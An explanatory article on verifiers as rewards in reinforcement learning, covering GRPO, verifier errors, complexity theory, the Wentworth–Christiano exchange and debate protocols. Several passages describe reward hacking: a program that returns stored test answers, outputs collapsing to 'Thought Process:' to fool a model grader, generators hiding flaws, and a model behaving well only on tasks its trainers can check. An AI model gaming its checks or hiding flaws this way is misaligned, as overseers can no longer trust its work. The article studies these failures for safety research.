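# Is checking a solution easier than producing one? Verifiers as rewards in reinforcement learning

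## How reward checks work and what "easier" can mean

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a verifier scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The model being trained is called the generator, or policy. The verifier can be a few lines of code, a test suite, another model or a person. Since about 2024, developers of large language models have relied on reinforcement learning to improve their models at mathematics, programming and other tasks that a program can score automatically. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

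The practice rests on an old intuition that checking a solution is easier than producing one. If grading an answer took as much skill and effort as writing it, a developer would need a finished solver to train a solver. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike states the intuition as a general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. He gives the example of a large code base, where people miss bugs when they read the code. If a second model flags a possible bug, deciding whether it is real takes much less work than finding it would have.

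### One training step

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the procedure for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each step takes 32 questions. The model answers every question 16 times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, which makes 512 outputs. For a mathematics problem the verifier reads the final answer from a marked box and compares it with an answer key. For a competition programming problem it compiles the program and runs it on prepared test cases. In the simplest scheme an output that passes scores 1 and an output that fails scores 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded the model for laying out its reasoning in the right format.)

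An algorithm then turns the scores into a direction of change. DeepSeek used GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which compares each output only with the other outputs for the same question. For a group of G outputs with scores r₁ to r_G, the "advantage" of output i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where m is the mean of the group's scores and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. If 4 of 16 outputs pass, the mean is 0.25, each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The update makes the outputs with positive advantages likelier and the others less likely. Two further terms in the full objective limit the size of a single update and hold the model near a reference copy of itself.

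The formula compares each output only with the others for the same question, which is why GRPO often runs with many samples per question, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. When all 16 outputs get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is common. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) found that for one small, heavily trained model, only about a quarter of 136,000 training tasks still produced a mix of passes and failures. If only 1 of the 16 outputs passes, its advantage is +3.87, against −0.26 for each of the others, so training pushes the model strongly toward that output. This happens even if the verifier passed it by mistake, because the formula uses only the verifier's scores. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors,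 makes the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

During DeepSeek's main run, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run lasted 10,400 steps and produced about 5.3 million scored outputs. Human graders could hardly have scored that many, so how much work each check takes matters a great deal.

### When the score is wrong

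The true reward of an output is the score it would get from someone who judged it exactly as the designer intends. The verifier reward is the score it actually gets from the verifier. Training raises the verifier reward, which can differ from the true reward, as a small coding task shows.

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, and raises an error if there is none. The tests check that [4, 9, 7] gives 7, [1, 2] gives 1, and [5] raises an error with the message "too few values". One program does everything the task statement asks, so its true reward is 1, but its error message reads "list too short", so it fails the third test and scores 0, a false negative. Another program uses the expected wording but doesn't remove duplicates, so it returns 9 instead of 7 for [9, 9, 7]. It still scores 1, a false positive, because no test contains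 a repeated number. If both programs are sampled in the same group, GRPO makes the wrong one more likely and the right one less likely.

Real test suites have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of problems that models often failed in this well-known software repair benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject working solutions. If the tests used in training reject every working solution, the whole group scores 0 and the compute is wasted. If they reject only some, training favours solutions that match details the task statement never specified, as *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) points out.

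It also matters whether an error is random or systematic. A server crash that erases one score in fifty, whatever program the generator writes, is a random error. The missing test for duplicates is a systematic error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes this kind of error as a standing reward for a specific wrong program. The program passes every time, so taking more samples does not average the error away. A systematic false positive becomes an exploit when the generator can produce the wrong program often enough to collect the reward. A crude exploit here would be a program that only returns stored answers for the three test lists. Reward hacking is this kind of exploitation over a whole training run, with verifier reward rising while true reward stalls or falls.

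Gupta and Joshi note that the designer must decide what the true reward is. A correct answer reached through bad reasoning should receive a 1 if the designer cares only about final answers. If the designer wants valid reasoning, that 1 is a false positive, and a verifier that checks only the final answer cannot detect it.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei states the intuition as a law that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

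Wei calls a task verifiable if it has five properties. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes a few seconds, and many checks can run at once. The score closely follows a solution's real quality, which Wei calls low noise. The score also comes in degrees, so it can rank many solutions to one problem.

Most of this is plausible given how a training step works. Slow checks delay every update, and Guo and colleagues give long evaluation times as their reason for doing little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering. If all 16 attempts at a task fail, a graded score can still rank them, whereas a pass-or-fail score gives them all zero and so provides no training signal. But Wei's main evidence, that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them, is weaker than it looks. He also says that a benchmark without a clear, fast and reliable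 check would struggle to become popular, so existing benchmarks include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

Checking saves much more effort on some tasks than on others, and Wei sorts tasks into three classes accordingly. In the first, checking is much easier than solving. A Sudoku solver may have to try many candidates, while a checker only has to look through the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes of a finished grid and compare it with the printed clues. In the second, the two are about equally hard. Someone checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers without the answer does the same column-by-column addition as the solver, and even a clever shortcut has to read all the digits, which is already much of the work. In the third, checking is harder. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

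A task can become much easier to check than to solve when someone finds a better check. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) treats matrix multiplication as about as hard to check as to compute, which is true if the checker redoes the multiplication. But in the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds described a test that takes much less computation. It multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector and compares the results. Each try catches a wrong product with probability at least one half, so twenty tries leave less than one chance in a million of missing it.

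### Building the advantage in advance

Much of the advantage of checking comes from work done in advance. Checking the answer to a competition problem may mean solving the problem, unless an answer key reduces the check to comparing two short strings. Wei describes this as front-loading, because somebody does the work once and every later check takes little effort. Test suites do the same for programming problems.

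Building a set of problems with an answer key can be expensive. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems that took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to build. An answer key also exists only for problems that a person or program has already solved.

Their own project, a collection of 400 programs that generate problems and check the answers, often needs no solver. For sudoku, the program fills in a complete grid at random and then hides some of the cells. The checker accepts any completion that follows the rules, even if it differs from the original grid. For calculus, the program picks a function, differentiates it and asks the model to integrate the result, so the checker has the answer without computing an integral. Other tasks handicap the model. For example, it must sort a list by reasoning alone, while the checker may run a sorting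 program. This task is meant to exercise the model's reasoning, much as a pupil practises multiplication by hand when a calculator would be quicker, and doesn't show whether sorting is hard to do or to check.

Lu and colleagues applied the masking trick to ordinary text. A language model removes some key steps from a finished proof, textbook answer or forum post and writes several plausible but wrong replacements, and the generator has to pick the original. This yielded more than 700,000 tasks from material that earlier projects had discarded as impossible to check. The check is now trivial, but it only confirms that the generator chose the original passage, not that the proof is correct. With nine options, a random guess passes one time in nine. Adding these tasks to the training data of a model that had stopped improving still raised its score by 2.27 points across 15 benchmarks, while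 further training on the old data alone lowered it by 0.79 points.

Another way to make checking easier is to require a certificate, which is extra evidence supplied with a solution that makes the solution quick to check. John D. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the example of large primes. Proving that a number is prime takes a lot of computation, but the proof can come with a certificate that others can confirm quickly. Some optimization methods also produce evidence that their solution is the best possible, so a phone can check what a large computer found. Claims that no solution exists are usually harder to certify, since a failed search may only mean that the search was not thorough enough.

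When rules or certificates are used to check answers, nobody needs to have solved the problem first, so a guess-and-check system such as Google's AlphaEvolve can work on open problems. The verifier must still be correct. *UI-Mate* (2026), a project that trains models to operate computer software, requires every verifier to return 0 on the starting state of the task and 1 on a reference finish. This rules out some broken verifiers, but it covers only two states and a generator will reach many others, so a separate stage tests whether the verifier matches the instruction. Automating the design work is harder. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues found that frontier models of the time often struggled to invent tasks with a real gap in difficulty between solving and checking, and the team built all 400 programs by hand.

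### Three meanings of "easier"

The claim that checking a solution is easier than producing one can mean that checking takes less work, that it is more often correct, or that it stays accurate while a model trains against it. A verifier can have any one of these properties without the others.

"Easier" can mean taking less work, which is the simplest sense to measure. Zeng, He and colleagues had the same models answer questions that require web research and check proposed answers to such questions, then compared the average number of search tool calls for each task.

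| Question set (calls to solve / to check) | Qwen3-2507 | K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 32.4 / 11.3 | 27.8 / 11.2 | 75.3 / 18.0 |
| BrowseComp-zh | 18.8 / 9.7 | 38.2 / 6.3 | 48.3 / 9.0 |
| GAIA | 9.7 / 7.9 | 6.2 / 5.8 | 17.4 / 10.6 |

BrowseComp questions list several obscure conditions that the answer must meet, and GLM-4.5 made about four times as many calls to solve them as to check answers. On GAIA, K2 needed only about six calls to find an answer and almost as many to check one. Hardware can also eliminate the saving. In the theorem-proving experiments of *RLVP* (2026), the AI chip generated a proof step in milliseconds and then waited seconds for the proof checker, which ran on an ordinary processor. This compares single steps, and finding a whole proof can take many of them. Computer science has a theory of the time and computing resources that such tasks require.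 One of its open questions, P versus NP, is whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly.

A verifier that takes little computation to run can still be inaccurate, as one that accepts every answer would be. A model's accuracy at checking solutions is also hard to compare with its accuracy at producing them, because accepting or rejecting at random is right half the time, while a blind guess at the answer to a hard problem is almost never right. The difficulty of a check depends on what it must establish. In Leike's example, another model has already pointed out a bug, and confirming that one bug is far easier than certifying that a code base has none. According to *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), many everyday checks are one-sided in this way. Failing a fair unit test shows that a program is wrong, but passing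 it shows only that the program met one necessary condition.

A verifier that is accurate on a fixed set of outputs may become less accurate as the model trains. Suppose a model never solves a task, but 1 in 100 of its outputs contains a feature that makes the verifier accept it. The verifier judges 99% of these outputs correctly. If the model is then trained with GRPO in groups of 16 outputs, about 15% of groups will contain the feature at least once, and only the outputs with the feature will be rewarded. The other groups score zero throughout and change nothing, so every update from this task's rewards reinforces the error. If the feature eventually appears in every output, the verifier will always be wrong, even though its code has not changed.

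Gupta and Joshi collect real cases where a verifier's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it worked as a reward. One answer checker, xVerify, was far more accurate than a standard tool at classifying answers, yet it improved the trained model by only 0.8 points when used as the reward. In another study, the verifier was a language model that tended to accept stock opening phrases, and by the end of training 94.26% of the generator's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of compute.

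Each meaning of "easier" needs different evidence. Proofs about algorithms and counts of tool calls can settle whether checking takes less work than producing a solution. Measuring a verifier's accuracy requires outputs whose correctness is already known. Testing whether a verifier stays reliable as a model is optimized against it requires a training run in which the experimenters record both the true reward and the verifier's. Such runs are less common than audits of fixed sets of outputs, which supplied almost all the error rates that Gupta and Joshi gathered for common verifiers.

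## Proofs and counterexamples from computer science

Since the 1970s, complexity theorists have studied whether checking a solution takes less work than finding one. They count how many steps a task needs as its input grows, and their standard example is 3-SAT, a kind of logic puzzle.

### P, NP and 3-SAT

A 3-SAT puzzle consists of variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to find values that make every clause true, or to establish that there are none. Here is a small puzzle, in which ∨ stands for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

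$$(A \lor \lnot B \lor C) \land (\lnot A \lor B \lor C) \land (\lnot A \lor \lnot B \lor \lnot C)$$

Setting A and B to true and C to false solves the formula, since A satisfies the first clause, B the second and ¬C the third. Setting all three variables to true fails the third clause.

Checking an assignment takes one pass over the clauses. For a puzzle with 100 variables and 420 clauses, that is at most 1,260 lookups. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, about 10³⁰, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Better algorithms take far fewer steps. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an August 2026 entry in an online list of open problems, gives the record at that time as about 1.307ⁿ steps for n variables. For 100 variables that is roughly 4 × 10¹¹ steps, ignoring smaller factors, which is still hundreds of millions of times the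 work of checking an assignment.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. More exactly, a problem L is in NP if there are a polynomial-time verifier V and a polynomial q such that

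$$x \in L \iff \text{there is a } w \text{ with } |w| \le q(|x|) \text{ and } V(x,w)=1$$

Here x is the puzzle, w is the certificate and |x| is the length of x. For 3-SAT, the certificate is an assignment that satisfies the formula. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a verifier that can solve the puzzle quickly can ignore the certificate. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are equal. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) dates the question to 1971. Most researchers believe the classes differ. 3-SAT is a good test case because it is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

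The definition covers only "yes" answers. If a 3-SAT puzzle has no solution, nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that would always prove it. The claim is that all 10³⁰ assignments fail, so showing that one fails establishes very little.

NP is also a poor basis for a general claim about checking, because it includes only problems whose solutions are quick to check. The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes this objection in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He argues that P ≠ NP would establish only that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy. It would not establish how many of the tasks people care about are of this kind. It would also concern only the hardest instances of a problem at each size, and the tasks in a training set may be nothing like those.

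### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would mean that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed something stronger, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It holds that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^{cn} on n variables. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved this false. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result on his blog, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For a puzzle with n variables and m clauses, the new algorithm takes time

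$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough puzzles it drops below cn however small c is. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with an algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input, using 14 million tokens of output. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

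Solving 3-SAT is therefore closer in difficulty to checking a solution than most theorists had assumed, at least for enormous puzzles. The result also removes the support for many claims that other problems are hard. For example, theorists had used the hypothesis to argue that the obvious way to find k mutually connected points in a network is essentially the best possible. Fortnow points out that those claims may still be true, but they now need another argument.

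P versus NP remains open, because the new running time still grows faster than any polynomial. The algorithm also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. For example, translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears. It has no practical effect on 3-SAT either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm still tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. Fortnow, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), predicts that no version will ever beat the search method that working 3-SAT solvers already use.

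A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a result in the other direction, VP ≠ VNP. This is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that theorists had long regarded as an easier preliminary problem. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, circuits that only add and multiply need more than polynomially many operations to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. This proves that one specific computation is hard in a restricted model of computing. The general claim that some quickly checkable problems are slow to solve remains unproven, though it is widely believed.

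### Programs that halt and products of two primes

Wentworth also gives an example in which producing is easier than checking. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, such as one that prints a single word. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide whether an arbitrary program halts. If such a program H existed, someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". H would then be wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

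Several commenters replied that the comparison is uneven. The generator can produce any one program, while the verifier must handle every possible program. If both had to handle all programs, the generator's task would be impossible too. Programs that are trivial to write are also usually trivial to check. For example, a verifier that accepts only programs without loops or recursive calls will never be wrong about those it accepts, and it will accept a program that simply prints a word.

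Another commenter defended the theory. P versus NP compares solving and checking for the same yes-or-no question. Checking can never be harder in that comparison if one may choose the form of the certificate, because the verifier can accept an empty certificate and run the solver. Wentworth's generator creates an instance whose answer is known in advance, rather than solving the question given to his verifier.

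When a generator uses randomness, information it supplies along with its solution can make checking much easier. A semiprime is a product of two primes, such as 8,051 = 83 × 97. A large semiprime is easy to produce by picking two large primes at random and multiplying them. The commenter who raised this example knew of no way to confirm that a number is a semiprime without factoring it, which is very hard for large numbers. But if the generator also outputs the factors, the verifier can quickly multiply them and test each for primality. The factors serve as a certificate, which takes no extra work to produce because the generator had to pick them anyway.

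One reply to Wentworth applies the same remedy to the halting problem. A claim that a program halts should come with a proof, and the verifier may reject any proof that is too hard to follow. The verifier then only has to check whether the proof is valid, which is a routine computation. This moves the work to the generator, which has to write programs it can prove will halt. Many correct programs will be rejected because the generator can't supply a proof, and in training each of those rejections would be a false negative.

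### The exchange between Wentworth and Christiano

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, responded to Wentworth with everyday cases. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He thought the halting example was about borderline cases. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches tall, but confirming that a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough takes very precise instruments. The person who ordered the pile can avoid needing them by asking for a taller one. Likewise, a customer who receives a program that halts only if the standard axioms of arithmetic contain a contradiction can send it back and ask for one that more clearly halts.

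Wentworth answered that this works poorly against an adversary. A generator trying to get bad work accepted will avoid borderline cases and look for ones that seem clear but are wrong, and the verifier must be right about all of them. He thought reviewing looks easy mainly because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing an error meant a death sentence, he argued, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would then feel competent to write papers either. Wentworth also argued that it is easier to write a secure program than to establish that somebody else's program is secure.

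Christiano granted the last point for arbitrary software but said that delegation doesn't depend on it. Finding flaws is hard because an attacker can concentrate on hiding one while a defender has to search everywhere. But confirming a flaw once it's found is usually easy, and AI systems can do the finding. He thought a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough.

Whether that is enough in reinforcement learning depends on how the designer sets the rewards. Suppose an exploit passes 70% of the time and an honest attempt at the same hard task passes 20% of the time. With rewards of 1 and 0, the exploit earns 0.7 on average and the honest attempt earns 0.2, so training favours the exploit even though the verifier catches it 30% of the time. People who commit fraud risk prison, but a caught exploit scores 0, the same as any other failure. If a caught exploit scored −5 instead, exploits would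 average −0.8. But the verifier would then have to tell an exploit from an honest mistake, which is harder than judging whether a solution is correct.

Another commenter asked how the process of finding and fixing flaws is supposed to end. An assistant points out flaws one at a time, and someone repairs each one. When the assistant reports nothing further, the developer needs to know whether any flaws remain. Anyone can check a flaw once it has been pointed out, as with a satisfying assignment in 3-SAT. Saying that no flaws remain is like saying that a formula has no satisfying assignment. A further comment explicitly made this comparison for plans, saying that having a plan does not make it easy to check that no harmful message is hidden in it, even when there is none.

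The two also disagreed about whether there are flaws that people can't confirm even when someone points them out. Wentworth noted that people would mostly fail to notice such cases, so not having seen any is weak evidence that none exist. He suggested jury trials as indirect evidence that they do, since juries are unreliable even though each side's lawyer can point out the holes in the other's case. A reply gave other possible reasons for this unreliability, such as jurors who misunderstand or ignore the legal standard. Christiano thought researchers could investigate the question by degrees, looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. In software, a working attack shows that a flaw is real even to someone who can't follow the reasoning. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking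 code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone pointed them out.

The contest is limited evidence because human programmers write the entries, and a trick that nobody could understand would be unlikely to win. But Christiano's proposal suits reinforcement learning because it replaces the question of whether undetectable flaws exist with the questions of whether a particular generator can find them and how long a particular verifier takes to confirm them.

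Engineers can address part of Wentworth's concern by restricting what the generator may submit. One commenter gave the example of websites that let visitors format text in a simple markup language instead of raw HTML. Harmless HTML is easy to write, but it is difficult to confirm that a given piece of HTML is harmless. The simpler language leaves little need for that check, but visitors can't do everything that HTML allows.

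Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He wrote that Christiano's underlying intuition seems to be not just that checking is easier than producing, but that checking solutions is generally easy in some sense, which would make delegation generally viable. Checking can be easier than producing without being easy. A security check of a large program may take a month and still be easier than writing the program. That is enough to make hiring a programmer worthwhile, but a month-long check is too slow for a training run that needs millions of scores.

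### Leike's principle and assistants that help with checking

Jan Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation is a claim about practice. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he cites NP as the classical example and then gives everyday ones. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play, and buyers can choose a smartphone they couldn't build. Leike acknowledges exceptions in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. An audience member pointed out that digital signatures do fit the principle, since anyone can check one but only the holder of a secret key can produce it. Leike is concerned with whether the principle holds for the tasks that people want AI to do, and he argues that it holds for research, including AI alignment research.

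His plan for tasks that people can't evaluate alone is to build up in levels. People can reliably evaluate level-one tasks without help, and they can evaluate level-two tasks with an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, such as pointing out bugs that a person can then confirm. Level-three tasks need an assistant trained on level-two tasks, and so on. In research, level two contains work with no flaw that a person could confirm once it was pointed out. At level three, a criticism may be too hard for a person to judge, so it also has to survive criticism.

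In an experiment Leike described, people found more flaws in summaries when they had critiques written by a language model. This supports the idea that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find, although Leike said the effect was still fairly subtle.

The scheme depends on knowing when to trust the assistant. Confirming a bug may require a complicated test case, which may have bugs of its own, so checking the test case becomes another task for another assistant. Leike also worries that a model may be better than its trainers at judging a task's level. It could then behave well only on tasks they can check. His principle therefore covers only outputs whose flaws an available assistant can find, and the trainers have no sure way to tell which outputs those are.

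### Checking a stronger prover by asking questions

Computer scientists have proved how much a weak verifier can check in an interactive proof, where a powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim and a verifier with limited computing time asks it a series of questions. The verifier uses random numbers that the prover can't predict. It must be likely to accept a true claim, and unlikely to accept a false one no matter how the prover answers. Repeating the exchange can make the chance of error arbitrarily small.

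Interaction lets a verifier confirm that a 3-SAT puzzle has no solution, or that it has exactly K solutions, which short certificates cannot do as far as anyone knows. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published the method, called the sum-check protocol, in 1990. The protocol starts by converting the puzzle into arithmetic. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0, "not x" becomes 1 − x, "and" becomes multiplication, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The result is a polynomial that equals 1 for assignments that solve the puzzle and 0 for all others, so the sum of its values over all assignments is the number of solutions.

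The small formula "a or b" can show how the verifier catches a false claim. The formula is true for three of the four assignments, and its polynomial is g(a, b) = a + b − ab. Suppose the prover claims that the formula is true for all four. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after dividing by 101 counts.

1. The verifier asks for g(a, 0) + g(a, 1) as a function of a. The correct answer is a + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, which would expose the false claim. So the prover sends 2a + 1, whose values add up to 4.
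2. The verifier picks a random value for a, say 5. The prover's function gives 11 there, while the correct value is 6. The prover now has to defend the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 11.
3. The verifier asks for g(5, b) as a function of b. The correct answer is 5 − 4b, but the prover sends b + 5, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11.
4. The verifier picks a random value for b, say 7, and works out g(5, 7) = −23, which is 78 modulo 101. The prover's function gives 12, so the verifier rejects the claim.

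The prover avoids detection only if a randomly picked value is one where the false function and the correct one agree. Two different straight lines agree in at most one place, so the chance is at most 1 in 101 per round, or about 2% in total. With 100 variables, 420 clauses and a prime above 2¹⁰⁰ in place of 101, the chance is below 1 in 10²⁵. The verifier asks only 100 questions and evaluates the polynomial once, although the claim concerns 10³⁰ assignments.

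Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists write the result as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. PSPACE contains all of NP and also the problems of proving a "no" answer, which NP leaves out.

So a verifier can be much weaker than the prover and still be almost impossible to fool. But the proof requires the verifier to have the complete formula, because it has to translate the formula into a polynomial and evaluate that polynomial at points such as a = 5 that mean nothing in the original puzzle. If part of the check is a black box, which the verifier can query but not look inside, the theorem can fail. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) reports that Adam Bouland and colleagues constructed a black box for which some problems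 that a quantum computer solves efficiently have no interactive proof. A person's opinion of an essay is a black box in this sense, because the verifier can ask for it but has no formula to translate.

The honest prover may also need an enormous amount of computation. In the example, it has to add up g over all remaining assignments, which for large puzzles is at least as hard as solving them. A trained model can't do that, so a guarantee about provers with unlimited computation may not help it much.

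### Debate between two models

An unnamed audience member at Leike's talk said he often hears physicists make claims about quantum gravity that he can't assess, and has learned to get two of them to argue. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed a formal version of this in 2018, in which two models take opposite sides of a question and a weaker verifier decides which one wins. The hope is that refuting a false claim is easier than defending it.

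For example, suppose one model claims that a program gives a certain result after a million steps. It must also state what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point. If the result is wrong, there is an error in the first half or the second, and the opponent names the half it disputes. The first model then states the contents of memory at the middle of that half. After 20 rounds, the dispute has shrunk to a single step, which the verifier carries out itself. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round, so with perfect players a polynomial-time verifier can settle any question in PSPACE.

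Debate lets a verifier check the same class of problems as a single prover does, without using polynomials. It also works better when a computation includes black-box steps, such as asking a person whether a paragraph is clear. The verifier has to ask the person only if the dispute narrows to that step. A single prover could misreport one such answer among millions, with no opponent to point it out.

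However, the opponent must know which half to dispute. It does if it can rerun the computation, but it may not if the dispute is over an ordinary argument. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this difficulty in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A model can support a false conclusion with, say, a hundred plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong, without either side knowing which. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to show the verifier a specific error. If only one step is wrong, a verifier that checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding it. This undermines Christiano's assumption, in his exchange with Wentworth, that somebody will be able to point out the flaw.

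Later work tries to limit how much the honest side has to compute. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed protocols in which the honest model needs only polynomially many steps to win, even if its opponent can use exponentially many. The protocols apply to questions that people could in principle answer by following an explicit procedure. That procedure may include human judgements, but the verifier consults a person about only a few of them. In 2025 the same researchers addressed obfuscated arguments. One model breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other gives each a probability, so it doesn't have to find the faulty one. The honest side can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that tiny changes in those probabilities don't change the conclusion. An argument that needs every one of a hundred steps to hold doesn't meet this condition,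 so the protocol favours claims with more robust support.

### Tasks without a formal specification

All of these theorems require an exact definition of a correct answer. A task such as "write a helpful summary" has no such definition, so it is neither in NP nor outside it, and the theorems don't apply to it. Someone could define a correct summary as one that contains five listed facts, but the theorems would then cover only whether a summary contains those facts, not whether it is helpful.

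Even in mathematics, a person has to check that the formal statement matches what people mean by it. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. That program can confirm only that the proof establishes the statement it was given. Szeider read the statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. He could do this because the hypothesis fits in one line, but a specification of what a large program should do can take as much work to write as the program, and it can have mistakes of its own.

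Debate seems better suited to informal tasks, since the verifier only has to settle one small question at the end. But the basic theorem assumes that the verifier answers it correctly. A majority vote among several people reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If people reliably find a confident tone convincing, a model that has learned this can steer the debate towards a question that they will decide by tone.

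The theorems also assume players that make the best possible moves, but training produces models that make whatever moves have earned reward so far. An honest model that hasn't learned to find its opponent's errors will lose debates it should win, and the verifier will reward the wrong side.

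## Mathematical models of training against a faulty verifier

Researchers have modelled reinforcement learning mathematically to find out when a faulty verifier still improves the generator. Their answers depend mostly on what they assume about the verifier's errors.

### Random errors and Youden's J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, start with a single task and a verifier that makes only random errors. It accepts each correct output with probability a and each wrong output with probability b, whatever else the output contains. The difference between the two is Youden's J:

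$$J = a - b$$

A verifier that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that guesses by coin flip has a J of 0. If J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than correct ones.

Let w be the probability that the generator's output is wrong. The average score is then m = a(1 − w) + bw. GRPO's advantage formula uses this average and the standard deviation s, which for pass-or-fail scores is √(m(1 − m)). Correct outputs therefore have an average advantage of (a − m)/s and wrong outputs have one of (b − m)/s. The average m cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the gap is

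$$\frac{a-m}{s} - \frac{b-m}{s} = \frac{J}{s}$$

The next step is to turn this gap into a rate of change. Suppose one adjustable number z sets the probability of a wrong output, through w = 1/(1 + e^{−z}). Averaged over many samples, a training step changes z by −w(1 − w) times the gap, multiplied by the learning rate η. A small change in z in turn changes w by w(1 − w) times as much. Together these give the equation of motion:

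$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{s} \, w^2 (1-w)^2$$

Every factor on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is above 0, wrong outputs become rarer until they disappear. If J is 0, their share only drifts randomly because of sampling. If J is below 0, the model unlearns the task and wrong outputs replace correct ones. In this mathematical model, a verifier is good enough if J is above 0, even if it makes many mistakes. Its mistakes then slow training but don't change where it ends, which is what "rate or fate" in the paper's title refers to.

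The equation also shows that a model can't learn a solution it never samples, however good the verifier is, because the right-hand side stays at zero when w is exactly 1. Solutions that it samples very rarely are nearly as hard to learn. If 1 output in 100,000 is correct, only about 1 in 6,250 groups of 16 outputs will contain a correct one. Similarly, an exploitable flaw in the verifier has no effect on training until the model samples an output that triggers it.

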